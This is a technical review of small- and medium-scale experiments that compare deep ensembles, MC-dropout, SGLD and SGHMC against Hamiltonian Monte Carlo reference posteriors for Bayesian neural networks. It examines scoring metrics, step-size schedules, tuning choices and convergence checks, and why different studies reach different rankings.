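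The classification problem has 1,040 points in a plane, 520 from each of two classes. All of them have x₁ between 0 and 3 and x₂ between −3 and 3. A single network with the same hidden layers outputs the two class scores, and it has 162 weights.

The reference for both problems is a NUTS run with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws. Every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is KL(method ‖ HMC), computed over x from −7 to 7 for regression and over the square from −6 to 6 in both coordinates for classification. In regression, the score depends only on means and variances because of the single-Gaussian approximation.

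All four methods use the same prior as the reference. For ensembles and MC-dropout, the prior becomes weight decay in the training loss, so the ensemble members are not pure maximum-likelihood fits. All runs use batches of 32 points, and the table gives the other settings.

| Method | Epochs per run | Settings | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 150 per member | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1,024 members, divided into 1,024/M ensembles |
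| MC-dropout | 300 | Adam, learning rate 0.001; drop probability 0.2 (regression) or 0.1 (classification) | 10 networks |
| SGLD | 38,400 | Initial step 0.01 (regression) or 0.05 (classification) | 6 chains |
| SGHMC | 38,400 | Initial step 0.001 (regression) or 0.01 (classification); friction 0.1 | 6 chains |

The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. The repeats give a mean and a standard deviation for every point on the curves. For ensembles, these come from 128 separate ensembles at M = 8 but only four at M = 256.

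Dropout acts only on the first hidden layer, which has 10 units, so each network has 1,024 possible masks, most of them rare. In classification, where the drop probability is 0.1, 35% of passes drop no unit and 39% drop exactly one, so about three quarters of passes use one of 11 networks. The average therefore settles quickly as M grows, and most of the networks in it differ from one another by at most two units.

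Gustafsson and colleagues tried drop probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in regression, and also 0.5 in classification, and kept the one that performed best against the reference. This favours MC-dropout, since an ordinary user has no HMC run to tune against. However, the value chosen for regression was the largest they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

### Which method came closest

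With Adam, ensembles were consistently the closest to HMC on both problems, and Gustafsson and colleagues specifically note that ensembles outperformed MC-dropout. They judged that even fairly small ensembles approximated HMC reasonably well, and illustrated this with M = 16.

The study's *Supplementary Material* repeats the comparison with the ensembles and dropout networks trained by plain SGD or SGD with momentum instead. Ensembles stayed ahead in classification, but SGLD and SGHMC did better in regression. In a further run, the chains received 64 times the training of one ensemble member instead of 256 times, and the ensembles trained with momentum were again consistently ahead in regression.

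| Problem | Optimiser for ensembles and MC-dropout | Epochs per chain | Closest to HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Adam | 38,400 | Ensembles |
| Regression | SGD | 38,400 | SGLD and SGHMC |
| Regression | SGD with momentum | 38,400 | SGLD and SGHMC |
| Regression | SGD with momentum | 9,600 | Ensembles |
| Classification | Any of the three | 38,400 | Ensembles |

The results are plotted as curves without a table of values, so the order of the methods is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. For regression, the plot's axis goes up to 4 with the full-length chains and up to 10 with the shorter ones, so shortening the chains probably made them perform much worse.

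### What the optimiser changes

Changing the optimiser was enough to reverse the ranking in regression, even though the ensembles still consisted of networks trained from random starts. The uneven noise is a plausible reason. The Gaussian loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so once a network has learned the noise levels, the same error in the mean produces a gradient about 400 times larger at x = −3 than at x = 3. Plain SGD needs a learning rate small enough for the largest gradients, while Adam's rescaling helps when gradients differ this much.

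Training for 150 epochs is about 4,800 steps, and SGD may not have converged in that time. The appendix gives no learning rates for the SGD runs, so it is hard to tell. If this explanation is right, the regression result with SGD comes from an ensemble of poorly trained members, and better tuning might restore the ensemble's lead. The classification loss does not divide by a predicted variance, which fits with the ensembles staying ahead there under every optimiser.

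The optimiser can also change the ensemble's spread directly. Under HMC, a weight with no effect on the fit follows the prior, so its standard deviation is 1. In an ensemble, only weight decay acts on such a weight. SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 would shrink it by about 1% over 4,800 steps, so the members would keep the spread of their starting values. The study used PyTorch's default initialisation, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 in a layer with ten inputs. Adam would scale up the tiny gradient from weight decay and bring the weight close to zero in every member.

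Neither optimiser reproduces the posterior for such a weight, so the Adam ensembles must score well for another reason, perhaps because their members settle in different minima and extrapolate differently. Gustafsson and colleagues favour this explanation, attributing the success of ensembles to random starts that reach several modes of the posterior. The toy experiment is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of the random starts. A direct test would give all the members the same starting weights and vary only the data order, then check how much of the advantage disappears.

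### How much training lies behind each point

The plots show M on the horizontal axis for all four methods, but M relates to training differently for each.

| M | Ensemble, epochs | MC-dropout, epochs | One chain, epochs | Chain's training relative to ensemble's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,200 | 300 | 38,400 | 32 times |
| 16 | 2,400 | 300 | 38,400 | 16 times |
| 32 | 4,800 | 300 | 38,400 | 8 times |
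| 64 | 9,600 | 300 | 38,400 | 4 times |
| 128 | 19,200 | 300 | 38,400 | 2 times |
| 256 | 38,400 | 300 | 38,400 | Equal |

Each additional ensemble sample requires training another network, whereas each additional SGLD or SGHMC sample is another set of weights saved from a run of the same length, which adds only storage and prediction time. Because the run contains a fixed amount of information, the SGLD and SGHMC curves should be fairly flat after the first few samples. A flat curve here is therefore not evidence that either method would fail to improve with more computation.

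At small M, the chains have an advantage in training. At M = 8, each chain has had 32 times as much training as the ensemble, yet the Adam ensemble is still closer to HMC on both problems. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for ensembles. MC-dropout is at a disadvantage because it never trains for more than 300 epochs, but its training length matters less, since longer training would not make the masks follow the posterior.

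The methods can be compared at equal training and equal M in only two cases. At M = 256 with the full-length chains, the Adam ensembles lead on both problems. At M = 64 with the shortened chains, which take 9,600 epochs as the ensembles do, the momentum ensembles lead in regression, although the full-length chains had done better than momentum ensembles. If the full-length chains' lead extended to M = 256, the ranking at equal training changed between 9,600 and 38,400 epochs. That would fit the theory, in which a chain needs a long run before its lower limit error can show. But the evidence for the change would come from two budgets on one problem, with one optimiser and six chains per method.

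### Draws from the end of a shrinking schedule

The chains lower their step size throughout the run. After t of T steps it is

$$\alpha_t=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac tT\right)^{0.9},$$

which reaches zero at the end. All the saved draws come from the last quarter of the run, at even intervals. The step size has already fallen to 29% of its initial value when saving begins.

How far a Langevin chain can explore depends on the sum of its step sizes more than on the number of steps. The last quarter of the run accounts for a share of

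$$\frac{\int_{0.75}^{1}(1-u)^{0.9}\,du}{\int_{0}^{1}(1-u)^{0.9}\,du}=0.25^{1.9}\approx 0.07.$$

So 93% of the chain's movement takes place before the first saved draw. The later half of the draws covers only 2% of the summed step size, so these draws are even closer together. At M = 256, neighbouring draws are always about 38 epochs apart, but the summed step size between the last two is less than half a percent of that between the first two, so the last few draws must be almost identical.

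Small steps reduce a chain's limit error. But Gustafsson and colleagues use a plain average, without Welling and Teh's weighting by step size, so the late draws, which are close together, count as much as the early ones. A chain that held its step size constant after burn-in, or varied it in cycles, would have spread its draws more widely over the same 38,400 epochs. The experiment therefore tests SGLD and SGHMC with one step-size schedule, which is probably not a good one for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

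### The scale of the SGLD steps

The number of independent draws in a chain also depends on the absolute size of its steps, and the printed step sizes are hard to reconcile with the printed equations. In the SGLD update, the step size multiplies the gradient of U, which is a sum over all the data. The initial step size for regression is 0.01, which is far too large for at least one weight, the constant that the mean network adds to its output. With the correct noise levels, the curvature λ of U along this weight is the sum of 1/σ² over the data, or about 1.8 million if the inputs are evenly spread. In the quadratic example, SGLD is stable only when αλ is below 2, so the largest stable step would be about 0.000001.

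The loss for ensembles and MC-dropout is on a different scale, equal to 2U/N in regression and U/N in classification, apart from constants. A step size of 0.01 is an ordinary learning rate for such a loss, and in regression it corresponds to α = 0.00002 in the update for U. The added noise should then have a variance of 2α, or 0.00004. The printed noise has a variance of 0.02, which is 500 times too large. With that noise, the chain would sample at a temperature of T = 500 instead of 1, and could hardly have come closer to HMC than any sensible ensemble. Most plausibly, the chains used the average loss with noise scaled to match.

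On that reading, the steps are too large for some weights and too small for others. An initial α of 0.00002 is still about 18 times the stability limit for the output constant. For SGLD to remain stable, it would have to overestimate the noise near x = −3, where the low noise causes most of the curvature. By this rough calculation, α falls below the limit only in the last 4% of the run, which supplies about a sixth of the saved draws. SGHMC does better because, with friction of 0.1, it covers about the same distance as SGLD while using a learning rate one tenth as large, and that rate is just within SGHMC's own limit for the output constant.

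A weight constrained only by the prior has the opposite problem, which is that its draws stay correlated. Its curvature is 1, and the correlation between two draws is roughly exp(−s), where s is the summed step size between them. Over the last quarter, s is about 0.93, so even the first and last saved draws have a correlation of about 0.4. For this weight, all the draws from a chain together give less information than two independent draws, whether M is 8 or 256. The same estimate holds for SGHMC. In the shortened runs, the correlation between the first and last saved draws rises to about 0.8.

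Weights that the data barely constrain mainly affect predictions away from the data, where HMC's uncertainty grows. If the chains were scaled in this way, any single run would tend to understate that uncertainty. This would also explain the weak results of the shortened chains. A different scaling would change these numbers, but a comparison that depends on how well a chain explores needs to report its effective sample size, or at least plot how its predictions vary over time.

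### Most of the score comes from outside the data

In regression, Gustafsson and colleagues compute the score over a range of 14 units, but the training inputs cover only 6 of them, so 57% of the range lies outside the data. In classification, the scored square has an area of 144 and the data rectangle an area of 18, which leaves 87.5% outside. Testing extrapolation is reasonable because a single trained network fails most visibly there, but averaging the score over a region mostly outside the data can hide what happens near the data.

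Suppose one classifier has an average KL of 0.01 inside the data rectangle and 0.30 outside, while another has 0.20 inside and 0.25 outside. Their overall scores are 0.264 and 0.244. The second classifier ranks better, although its KL is 20 times larger inside the rectangle, where most predictions would be made if new inputs resembled the training inputs.

In regression, however, an error in the mean adds (μ − μ_HMC)²/(2σ_HMC²) to the KL, so it matters most where HMC's predictive distribution is narrow. If HMC's standard deviation matches the true noise, an error of 0.02 in the mean adds about 4 at x = −3 but only 0.01 at x = 3. A method can therefore score much worse because of a tiny misfit at the left end of the data, where epistemic uncertainty is small. A poorly tuned optimiser could also have hurt the SGD ensembles in this way. Separate scores for inputs inside and outside the data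 range would show whether a method fails at fitting or at extrapolating.

Outside the data, the target also depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, HMC's predictions would generally become wider there. The only change to an ensemble would be weaker weight decay, because its random starts come from PyTorch's initialiser, which doesn't depend on the prior. A close match at one prior variance might therefore be partly because the initialiser happens to suit that prior. Repeating the experiment with several prior variances would show whether ensembles follow the posterior as it changes.

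### The order of the KL divergence

The score also treats overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. For two Gaussians with the same mean, let k be the method's standard deviation divided by HMC's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{method}\,\|\,\text{HMC})=-\log k+\frac{k^2}{2}-\frac12.$$

This grows with the square of k when k is large, but only logarithmically when k is small. Swapping the two distributions replaces k with 1/k.

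| Method's standard deviation relative to HMC's | KL(method ‖ HMC) | KL(HMC ‖ method) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.81 | 47.2 |
| Half | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Ten times | 47.2 | 1.81 |

The order used in the experiment therefore penalises too much spread more than too little, which can change a ranking. If one method's standard deviation is 0.4 times HMC's and another's is 1.8 times, their scores are 0.50 and 0.53, so the narrower method ranks slightly better. In the reverse order, the scores are 1.71 and 0.24, and the wider method ranks much better.

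The asymmetry is just as strong in classification. Suppose HMC gives two classes 0.5 each at an input far from the data, and a method gives one of them 0.999. KL(method ‖ HMC) is 0.69, about as high as it can go at this input. KL(HMC ‖ method) is 2.76 and grows without limit as the method becomes more confident. Held-out log-likelihood behaves like KL(HMC ‖ method), because the distribution that generates the data comes first in the divergence it estimates. A method could therefore look adequate in the toy experiment and do badly on unseen data for which it is overconfident.

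In the simple models, plain ensembles had too little spread, while SGLD and SGHMC had too much because of finite step sizes and mini-batch noise. If the same errors dominated here, the chosen order helped the ensembles. But if a chain explored slowly, it would also have too little spread, and the order would help it too. Computing both orders from the stored predictions would show which methods the choice helped, without any new training.

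### An unchecked reference

All the scores depend on one kind of NUTS run, and neither the paper nor its *Supplementary Material* reports a convergence check for it. The usual check is to start several chains from different weights and see whether their predictions agree. Even a small network's posterior can have separate regions whose networks extrapolate differently, and 2,000 iterations may not reach all of them.

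Ordinary sampling error in the reference is probably harmless. Even if its 1,000 draws were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the error in its estimated mean and variance would leave it within a KL of about 0.01 of its own limit in regression, which is tiny on an axis that runs up to 4. Missing a region of the posterior could matter much more, because it would typically make the reference too narrow and too similar to what one chain finds from one start. Ensembles, which begin from many starts, would then be penalized for variety that the true posterior contains. An incomplete reference is therefore more likely to have understated the ensembles' lead than to have created it.

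## Other small experiments and why their rankings differ

Gustafsson and colleagues found ensembles closest to HMC. Yao and colleagues ran a similar-sized comparison the same year and concluded that SGHMC's predictions were closest to HMC's. Both groups used small ReLU networks, the same Gaussian prior and a long HMC run as the reference, so the disagreement must come from something else, such as the data, the length of the chains or how they scored the predictions.

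### Ten methods on four small tasks

Yao and colleagues tested ten methods, including all four compared here, on two regression problems and two classification problems. Their HMC run had 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps each. They discarded the first 40,000 and kept every 20th draw after that, which left 500. The regression network has one hidden layer of 50 units, and the classification network has two hidden layers of 10 units each. For every method, they used 20 random restarts, kept the one with the highest log-likelihood on validation data, and averaged 500 draws. The ensemble's 500 draws came from 500 separately trained networks.

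The first regression is the cubic curve with a gap in the data, where the prior is too loose. The second is a wave, y = −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with 80 training inputs between 2 and 6 on either side of zero and only two in the middle. Yao and colleagues designed this task so that the prior's uncertainty suits the data. The table gives their results for the wave. RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the predicted mean, and coverage is the share of test targets inside the 95% intervals.

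| Method | RMSE | Held-out log-likelihood | Coverage | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| MC-dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |

SGLD is closest to HMC on RMSE, SGHMC on log-likelihood and coverage, and MC-dropout on interval width. MC-dropout's intervals have nearly the right width on average but miss 40% of the targets, so they must be too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. The log-likelihood depends heavily on a few large errors. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 2 lowers the log density by 50, so a handful of the 200 test points can determine the score. This is probably why the ensemble has the worst log-likelihood of the five methods despite covering almost as many targets as HMC.

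Yao and colleagues concluded, mainly from plots of the predictions, that SGLD drastically understates uncertainty, that SGHMC tends to overstate it but gets its general shape right, and that ensembles do well or badly depending on how much their members differ. One can check these conclusions by subtracting the width that the known noise alone would produce, which is 1.96 for the cubic and 0.78 for the wave. The remainder roughly measures epistemic uncertainty.

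| Mean width beyond the noise | HMC | MC-dropout | Ensemble | SGLD | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| Wave | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.84 |

On the cubic, SGHMC is the only one of the four methods with substantial epistemic uncertainty, and the ensemble has about a seventh as much as HMC. On the wave, the ensemble has about 70% of HMC's extra width, and SGHMC has nearly twice as much as HMC. The verdict in favour of SGHMC is therefore well supported on the cubic but doubtful on the wave.

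The classification tasks favour SGHMC more clearly. On the task where the prior suits the data, accuracy is between 81% and 85% for all four methods and 83% for HMC. The log-likelihoods are −0.34 for HMC, −0.33 for SGHMC, −0.58 for SGLD, −0.60 for the ensemble and −0.85 for MC-dropout. On the other task, all of them classify every test point correctly and the scores barely differ.

### When a worse approximation gets a better score

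On the cubic task, probabilistic backpropagation scores higher than HMC, −0.25 against −0.42. Three of the four methods compared here also score higher than HMC: the ensemble (−0.27), SGLD (−0.28) and MC-dropout (−0.33). SGHMC, which has the most realistic uncertainty in the gap, scores lowest at −0.53. Ranking the methods by this score would almost exactly reverse their ranking by epistemic width.

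Judging by the published numbers, the test targets seem to contain no noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, no prediction could average more than about −0.73 on noisy targets or have an RMSE far below 0.5. But probabilistic backpropagation has an RMSE of 0.12, and a predicted mean that accurate, with the correct noise level and no epistemic uncertainty, would score −0.25 on the true curve. Noise-free targets favor narrow predictions more than real observations would. On noisy targets, probabilistic backpropagation would score about −0.74, which is close to the maximum. HMC could at best have matched that, so the order would probably have stayed the same, but with a smaller gap.

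Deshpande and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary noisy test data, so the general point does not depend on this detail. In one example, they fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grows with x, using a model that assumes constant noise. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the highest held-out log-likelihood gives −0.29 to 1.99, which would leave a researcher unsure whether the slope differs from zero. The effect matters for tuning as well as scoring, because Yao and colleagues chose among restarts by validation log-likelihood and so may have rejected runs that were closer to the posterior. They report that choosing by the variational objective instead made no visible difference.

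There is a way to make the log-likelihood measure posterior accuracy. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* gives a proof that covers any method with predictions q. Draw a network from the prior, use it to generate a training set D and a test point (x, y), and repeat this many times. Then

$$\mathbb E\left[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\right]-\mathbb E\left[-\log p(y\mid x,D)\right]=\mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\right],$$

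where p is the exact predictive distribution. The right-hand side cannot be negative, so no approximation can beat the exact posterior on average. The difference between two methods' average scores equals the difference between their average KL divergences from the exact prediction, and no HMC run is needed to compute it. Yao and colleagues' matched tasks are a step in this direction, but each uses a single fixed function, and the guarantee holds only for an average over many networks drawn from the prior.

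### The same curves with larger networks

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, reused both of Yao and colleagues' regression curves and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 13 approximations with HMC on four regressions. For the two reused curves, their network has two hidden layers of 50 units rather than one, which increases the number of weights from 151 to about 2,700. They also raised the noise variance of the wave from 0.04 to 0.25.

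Their distance from HMC is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If a and a′ are independent draws from the method, and b and b′ from HMC, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\,\mathbb E\lVert a-b\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert a-a'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert b-b'\rVert.$$

The squared MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose HMC's draws predict −1 or 1 with equal probability and a method always predicts 0. The method's mean is right, but the squared MMD is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 because its predictions have no spread. Staber and Da Veiga computed the distance between sets of weights and also between the resulting predictions. They report that ensembles of 200 networks were the best approximation by both measures. On the cubic, the predictions closest to HMC's came from ensembles and from a variant of SGLD that reduces gradient noise with regularly updated control variates.

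They also measured how often 95% intervals cover the target, averaged over 500 training sets for each task. For each method, the table gives the coverage closest to 95% across ten step sizes and, for MC-dropout, also across the listed dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3.

| Task | MC-dropout | Ensemble | SGLD | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, no gap | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cubic with a gap | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
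| Wave, few points in the middle | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Random network, wide gaps | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The ensemble does well on the first three tasks but has the lowest coverage on the fourth. SGLD and SGHMC cover more targets there, but at those settings their mean predictions are worse than always predicting the average target. Tuning has a large effect even within one method. On the cubic, the ensemble's coverage is 0.74 at the step size with the most accurate mean and 0.96 at another, although the accuracy of the mean is the same to three decimal places at both.

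Plain control variates, which keep the anchor fixed at one trained solution, failed badly at large step sizes. On the cubic, the setting with the best coverage gave predictions with very large errors. Such errors are expected once the chain has moved far from the anchor.

### Dropout within an ensemble

An ensemble of dropout networks draws its samples from many trained networks, while MC-dropout uses only one. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, trained 1,024 networks for each method and used one random mask per network at prediction time. They tested the ensembles on three two-class problems in the plane with different amounts of class overlap. The network has two hidden layers of 10 units, and the reference combines four NUTS chains of 2,000 draws each.

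Dropout made the ensemble worse on all this toy data. This may be largely because the network is so small that removing one of its 10 units changes the function considerably. A new variant did better. It gives each unit two trained sets of incoming weights and picks one at random on every pass, so no unit is removed. Balabanov and colleagues report an average improvement of about 10% over plain ensembles, with the smallest gains where the classes overlap most. On the larger image task in the same paper, the ranking changed and ordinary dropout ensembles came closest to HMC.

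The experiment also gives a rare direct estimate of a plain ensemble's limit error. The average gap between the ensemble's class probabilities and HMC's was 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points on the square that contains the data, and 4.4 to 7.5 points on a square ten times as wide. With 1,024 independent members, sampling error can account for at most about 1.3 points of the gap, so most of the gap on the wider square would remain with unlimited members.

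### Comparisons with a weaker reference

In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Antorán, Liu and colleagues compared ensembles, MC-dropout and SGLD on two toy regressions whose true functions were drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. All three methods gave plausible uncertainty when the noise was constant, but too little epistemic uncertainty when the noise varied with the input. The paper reported "no clear best method". It used the Gaussian process's posterior as the reference, but a ReLU network has a different prior over functions, so even perfect sampling from the network's posterior would not have matched the reference exactly.

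Yao and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. Myshkov and Julier (2016) compared MC-dropout and two variational methods with mini-batch HMC on regression, and Zhao and Ji (2018) compared MC-dropout and one variational method with HMC and SGHMC on classification. Yao and colleagues criticize both studies for not establishing when good predictions imply a good posterior approximation.

Hernández, Vergara and colleagues (2018) had no reference posterior in *Improving Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Dropout*. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier reached 90.9% accuracy with SGHMC and 88.1% with SGLD, using 30 draws each. The difference more likely comes from how the software scales the step size or counts the steps than from momentum. Hernández and colleagues set the friction to 1, at which the SGHMC update keeps no velocity from the previous step and becomes SGLD.

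### The studies side by side

| | Yao and colleagues | Gustafsson and colleagues | Staber and Da Veiga | Balabanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 regressions, 2 classifications, about 80 training points each | 1 regression with 1,000 points, 1 classification with 1,040 | 4 regressions | 3 classifications |
| Hidden layers | 50 (regression); 10, 10 (classification) | 10, 10 | From 50, 50 to 100, 100, 100 | 10, 10 |
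| Prior on each weight | Gaussian, variance 1 | Gaussian, variance 1 | Gaussian, variance 1 | Gaussian |
| Training of networks | Adam | Adam; SGD in the supplement | Adam for single trained networks | Stochastic gradients on a variational loss |
| Tuning rule | Validation log-likelihood, best of 20 restarts | Dropout rate chosen against HMC | Ten step sizes, all reported | By hand |
| M | 500 | 8 to 256 | 200 for ensembles, 2,000 for the others | 1,024 |
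| Budget | 500 networks; 500,000 SGLD steps; 5 million SGHMC steps | 150 epochs per member, 300 for MC-dropout, 38,400 per chain | 200 networks; 100,000 iterations per chain | 1,024 networks per method |
| Metric | Plots, log-likelihood, coverage, interval width | KL(method ‖ HMC) | MMD, coverage | Agreement, gap in class probabilities |
| Closest to HMC | SGHMC | Ensembles (with Adam) | Ensembles | Two-set dropout ensemble, then plain ensemble |

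Network size cannot fully explain why the rankings differ. For classification, Yao et al. and Gustafsson et al. used the same hidden layers and prior, but they still disagreed about whether SGHMC or the ensemble was closer.

### How far the chains travelled

The distance the chain covers while saving draws is the most likely explanation for SGHMC's different results. In Gustafsson and colleagues' runs, the summed step size s over the saved part of the chain was probably about 0.9, which is equivalent to fewer than two independent draws for a weight that only the prior constrains.

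Yao and colleagues report a step of 0.002, a friction of 10 and a fresh momentum every 100 steps, so their last 10,000 iterations correspond to s of about 110, or more than 50 independent draws for a weakly constrained weight. Staber and Da Veiga's largest SGLD step was 0.00001, so the 50,000 steps after burn-in add up to 0.5. For their SGHMC, s is at most about 2.5. SGHMC thus came out ahead in the one study where it moved enough to explore the weakly constrained weights, while ensembles did so in the two where the chains hardly moved.

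SGLD's result in the Yao study is harder to explain. Even at the smallest step size tested, 50,000 saved steps would give s of at least 12 if the step stayed constant. Finite steps and mini-batch noise should then make the spread too large, but on the cubic it was almost zero. Yao and colleagues mention that SGLD followed its own step-size schedule. If the steps had become tiny by the time the draws were saved, the intervals would be narrow because the chain had stopped moving, not because of a general property of SGLD. SGHMC also took ten times as many gradient steps, so the two were not compared at equal computation.

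Lower mini-batch noise may also have helped SGHMC in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. In the one-weight regression, the excess variance for a given αλ is proportional to N/n, the number of training points divided by the batch size. Both groups used a batch size of 32, but Gustafsson and colleagues had many more training points, so their ratio was about 31, compared with 2.5 for Yao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues' toy problem had only 80 points, so each batch contained 40% of the data, which makes it an easy case for a mini-batch sampler.

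### Starting weights and scores

An ensemble's starting weights affect its spread wherever the data have little influence. Staber and Da Veiga drew theirs from a Gaussian with variance 1, the same distribution as their prior. In a network with 2,700 weights and about 100 data points, many directions in weight space barely affect the fit, so training can leave the weights there close to their starting values. If weight decay is weak, the ensemble then reproduces the prior in those directions, as HMC does. This would help explain why their ensemble came closest to HMC even when they compared the weights themselves. Gustafsson and colleagues' ensembles started from a much narrower distribution and still did well, so good predictions do not require starting from the prior. Yao and colleagues do not include the starting distribution in their list of ensemble settings.

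The choice of score also explains part of the conflict. One can test this roughly by applying Gustafsson and colleagues' KL divergence to Yao and colleagues' average interval widths, assuming each width holds at every input and ignoring errors in the mean.

| KL(method ‖ HMC) from average widths | Ensemble | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Wave | 0.03 | 0.19 |

SGHMC is closer on the cubic and the ensemble is closer on the wave, in both directions of the KL divergence. Someone who had tested only the wave with this score could have agreed with Gustafsson and colleagues, so the two studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

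Rankings also depend on the region where methods are scored. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares a Gaussian process, a variational network, a repulsive ensemble and a method that calibrates intervals on held-out data on a toy regression. All four gave similar means and intervals inside the training range but differed outside it, according to their modelling assumptions. Rankings from toy problems therefore mostly reflect how methods extrapolate, and they can change with the width of the gap in the training data or the size of the test region.

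### What the published results cannot separate

Any two of these studies differ in more than one respect. The two versions of the cubic task, for example, used different network depths, tuning rules, chain lengths and scores, and possibly different starting weights. Any of these differences could explain why the ensemble had a seventh of HMC's extra width in one version and ranked first in the other. A useful experiment would keep the task and reference fixed, start the ensemble once from the prior and once from a standard initialiser, and run the chains at several lengths.

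The references may also differ in quality. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a single NUTS chain describes a local mode and should not be treated as the true posterior, even though its own chain had an effective sample size of nearly 1,000. Sheinkman and Wade, in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, found that NUTS gave overly narrow intervals for a toy function, and suggested poor mixing as one possible cause. A reference confined to one mode would put ensembles at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues checked trace plots and autocorrelations of the weights, but neither would reveal a mode that the chain never visited.

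A stricter check is to test on datasets drawn from the prior, where no approximation can beat the exact posterior on average. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* reports that in earlier work, a sampled reference scored worse than the fast approximation it was meant to evaluate. The paper's own reference, which used 24 chains per task for a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, scored better than the approximation. None of the four studies in the table reports such a check.

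Chance can also affect the rankings. Staber and Da Veiga showed that measured coverage varies widely between training sets. On some sets, SGLD appears to reach its target coverage, although its average is far below the target. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which compares five-member ensembles, 50-pass MC-dropout and other methods on six regression datasets, argues that benchmarks with a single random seed fail in Bayesian deep learning. The error bars in the Yao study are small for most scores, but each task uses only one training set, so they cannot show whether a different 80 training points would have produced the same ranking.

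Only Gustafsson and colleagues varied M. The other studies used 200 to 2,000 draws, enough to make the sampling error of ensembles and MC-dropout small, so they mainly compare limit errors. They cannot show which method would be closest to HMC with five or ten draws. Since the expected disagreement grows with M, the 500-member ensemble that was too narrow on the cubic would have looked even narrower with the usual five members.

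## Larger networks compared with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference

Most of the toy networks had a few hundred or a few thousand weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on an image classifier with hundreds of thousands of weights and compared ensembles, SGLD and SGHMC with the HMC samples. They left out MC-dropout, but two later studies compared dropout methods with the same samples.

### The HMC run

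The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object. The classifier was a 20-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. To give the network a well-defined posterior, Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They also trained without random crops and flips, because a likelihood averaged over altered images has no clear meaning. They replaced ReLU units with smooth activation functions, which raised HMC's acceptance rate.

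The length of each trajectory came from a simple calculation. Suppose the data say nothing about a weight, so its posterior is the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Frictionless motion from position θ₀ with momentum r₀ then gives

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cos(t/\sigma)+\sigma r_0\sin(t/\sigma).$$

At t = πσ/2, a quarter of a period, the first term is zero and the new position is σr₀, which is independent of the old one. The prior variance was 1/5, so this time is about 0.702. A trajectory of this length takes 70,248 leapfrog steps of size 0.00001.

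Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 50 draws of each chain and kept 240 per chain, for a total of 720 across the three chains. The kept draws account for about 50 million of the run's 61 million epochs. The run used 40,960 of the training images so that they would divide evenly among 512 processors.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Izmailov and colleagues also tested how much the accept-or-reject step matters by switching it off and running 50 iterations at several step sizes. With a step size ten times larger, the average probability that a proposal would have been accepted fell from 72% to 22%, but the held-out log-likelihood only fell from −0.331 to −0.341. With a step size 50 times larger, the log-likelihood fell to −0.895. This supports Sommer and Rügamer's view that discretization error does little harm if the steps are reasonably small. These runs used full gradients, though,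 so they don't measure the effect of mini-batch noise.

### Whether the chains converged

Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with the R̂ statistic, which is the variance of a quantity over all chains pooled, divided by its average variance within a chain. If every chain covers the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. They computed it for the predicted probabilities on the test images and for the weights.

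About 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R̂ below 1.1. R̂ was also acceptable for most weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space. Some of this difference is unavoidable and harmless, since 16 interchangeable units have about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent orders and no chain will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. But we cannot tell from the weights' R̂ whether the chains differ only in this harmless way or also in ways that affect predictions.

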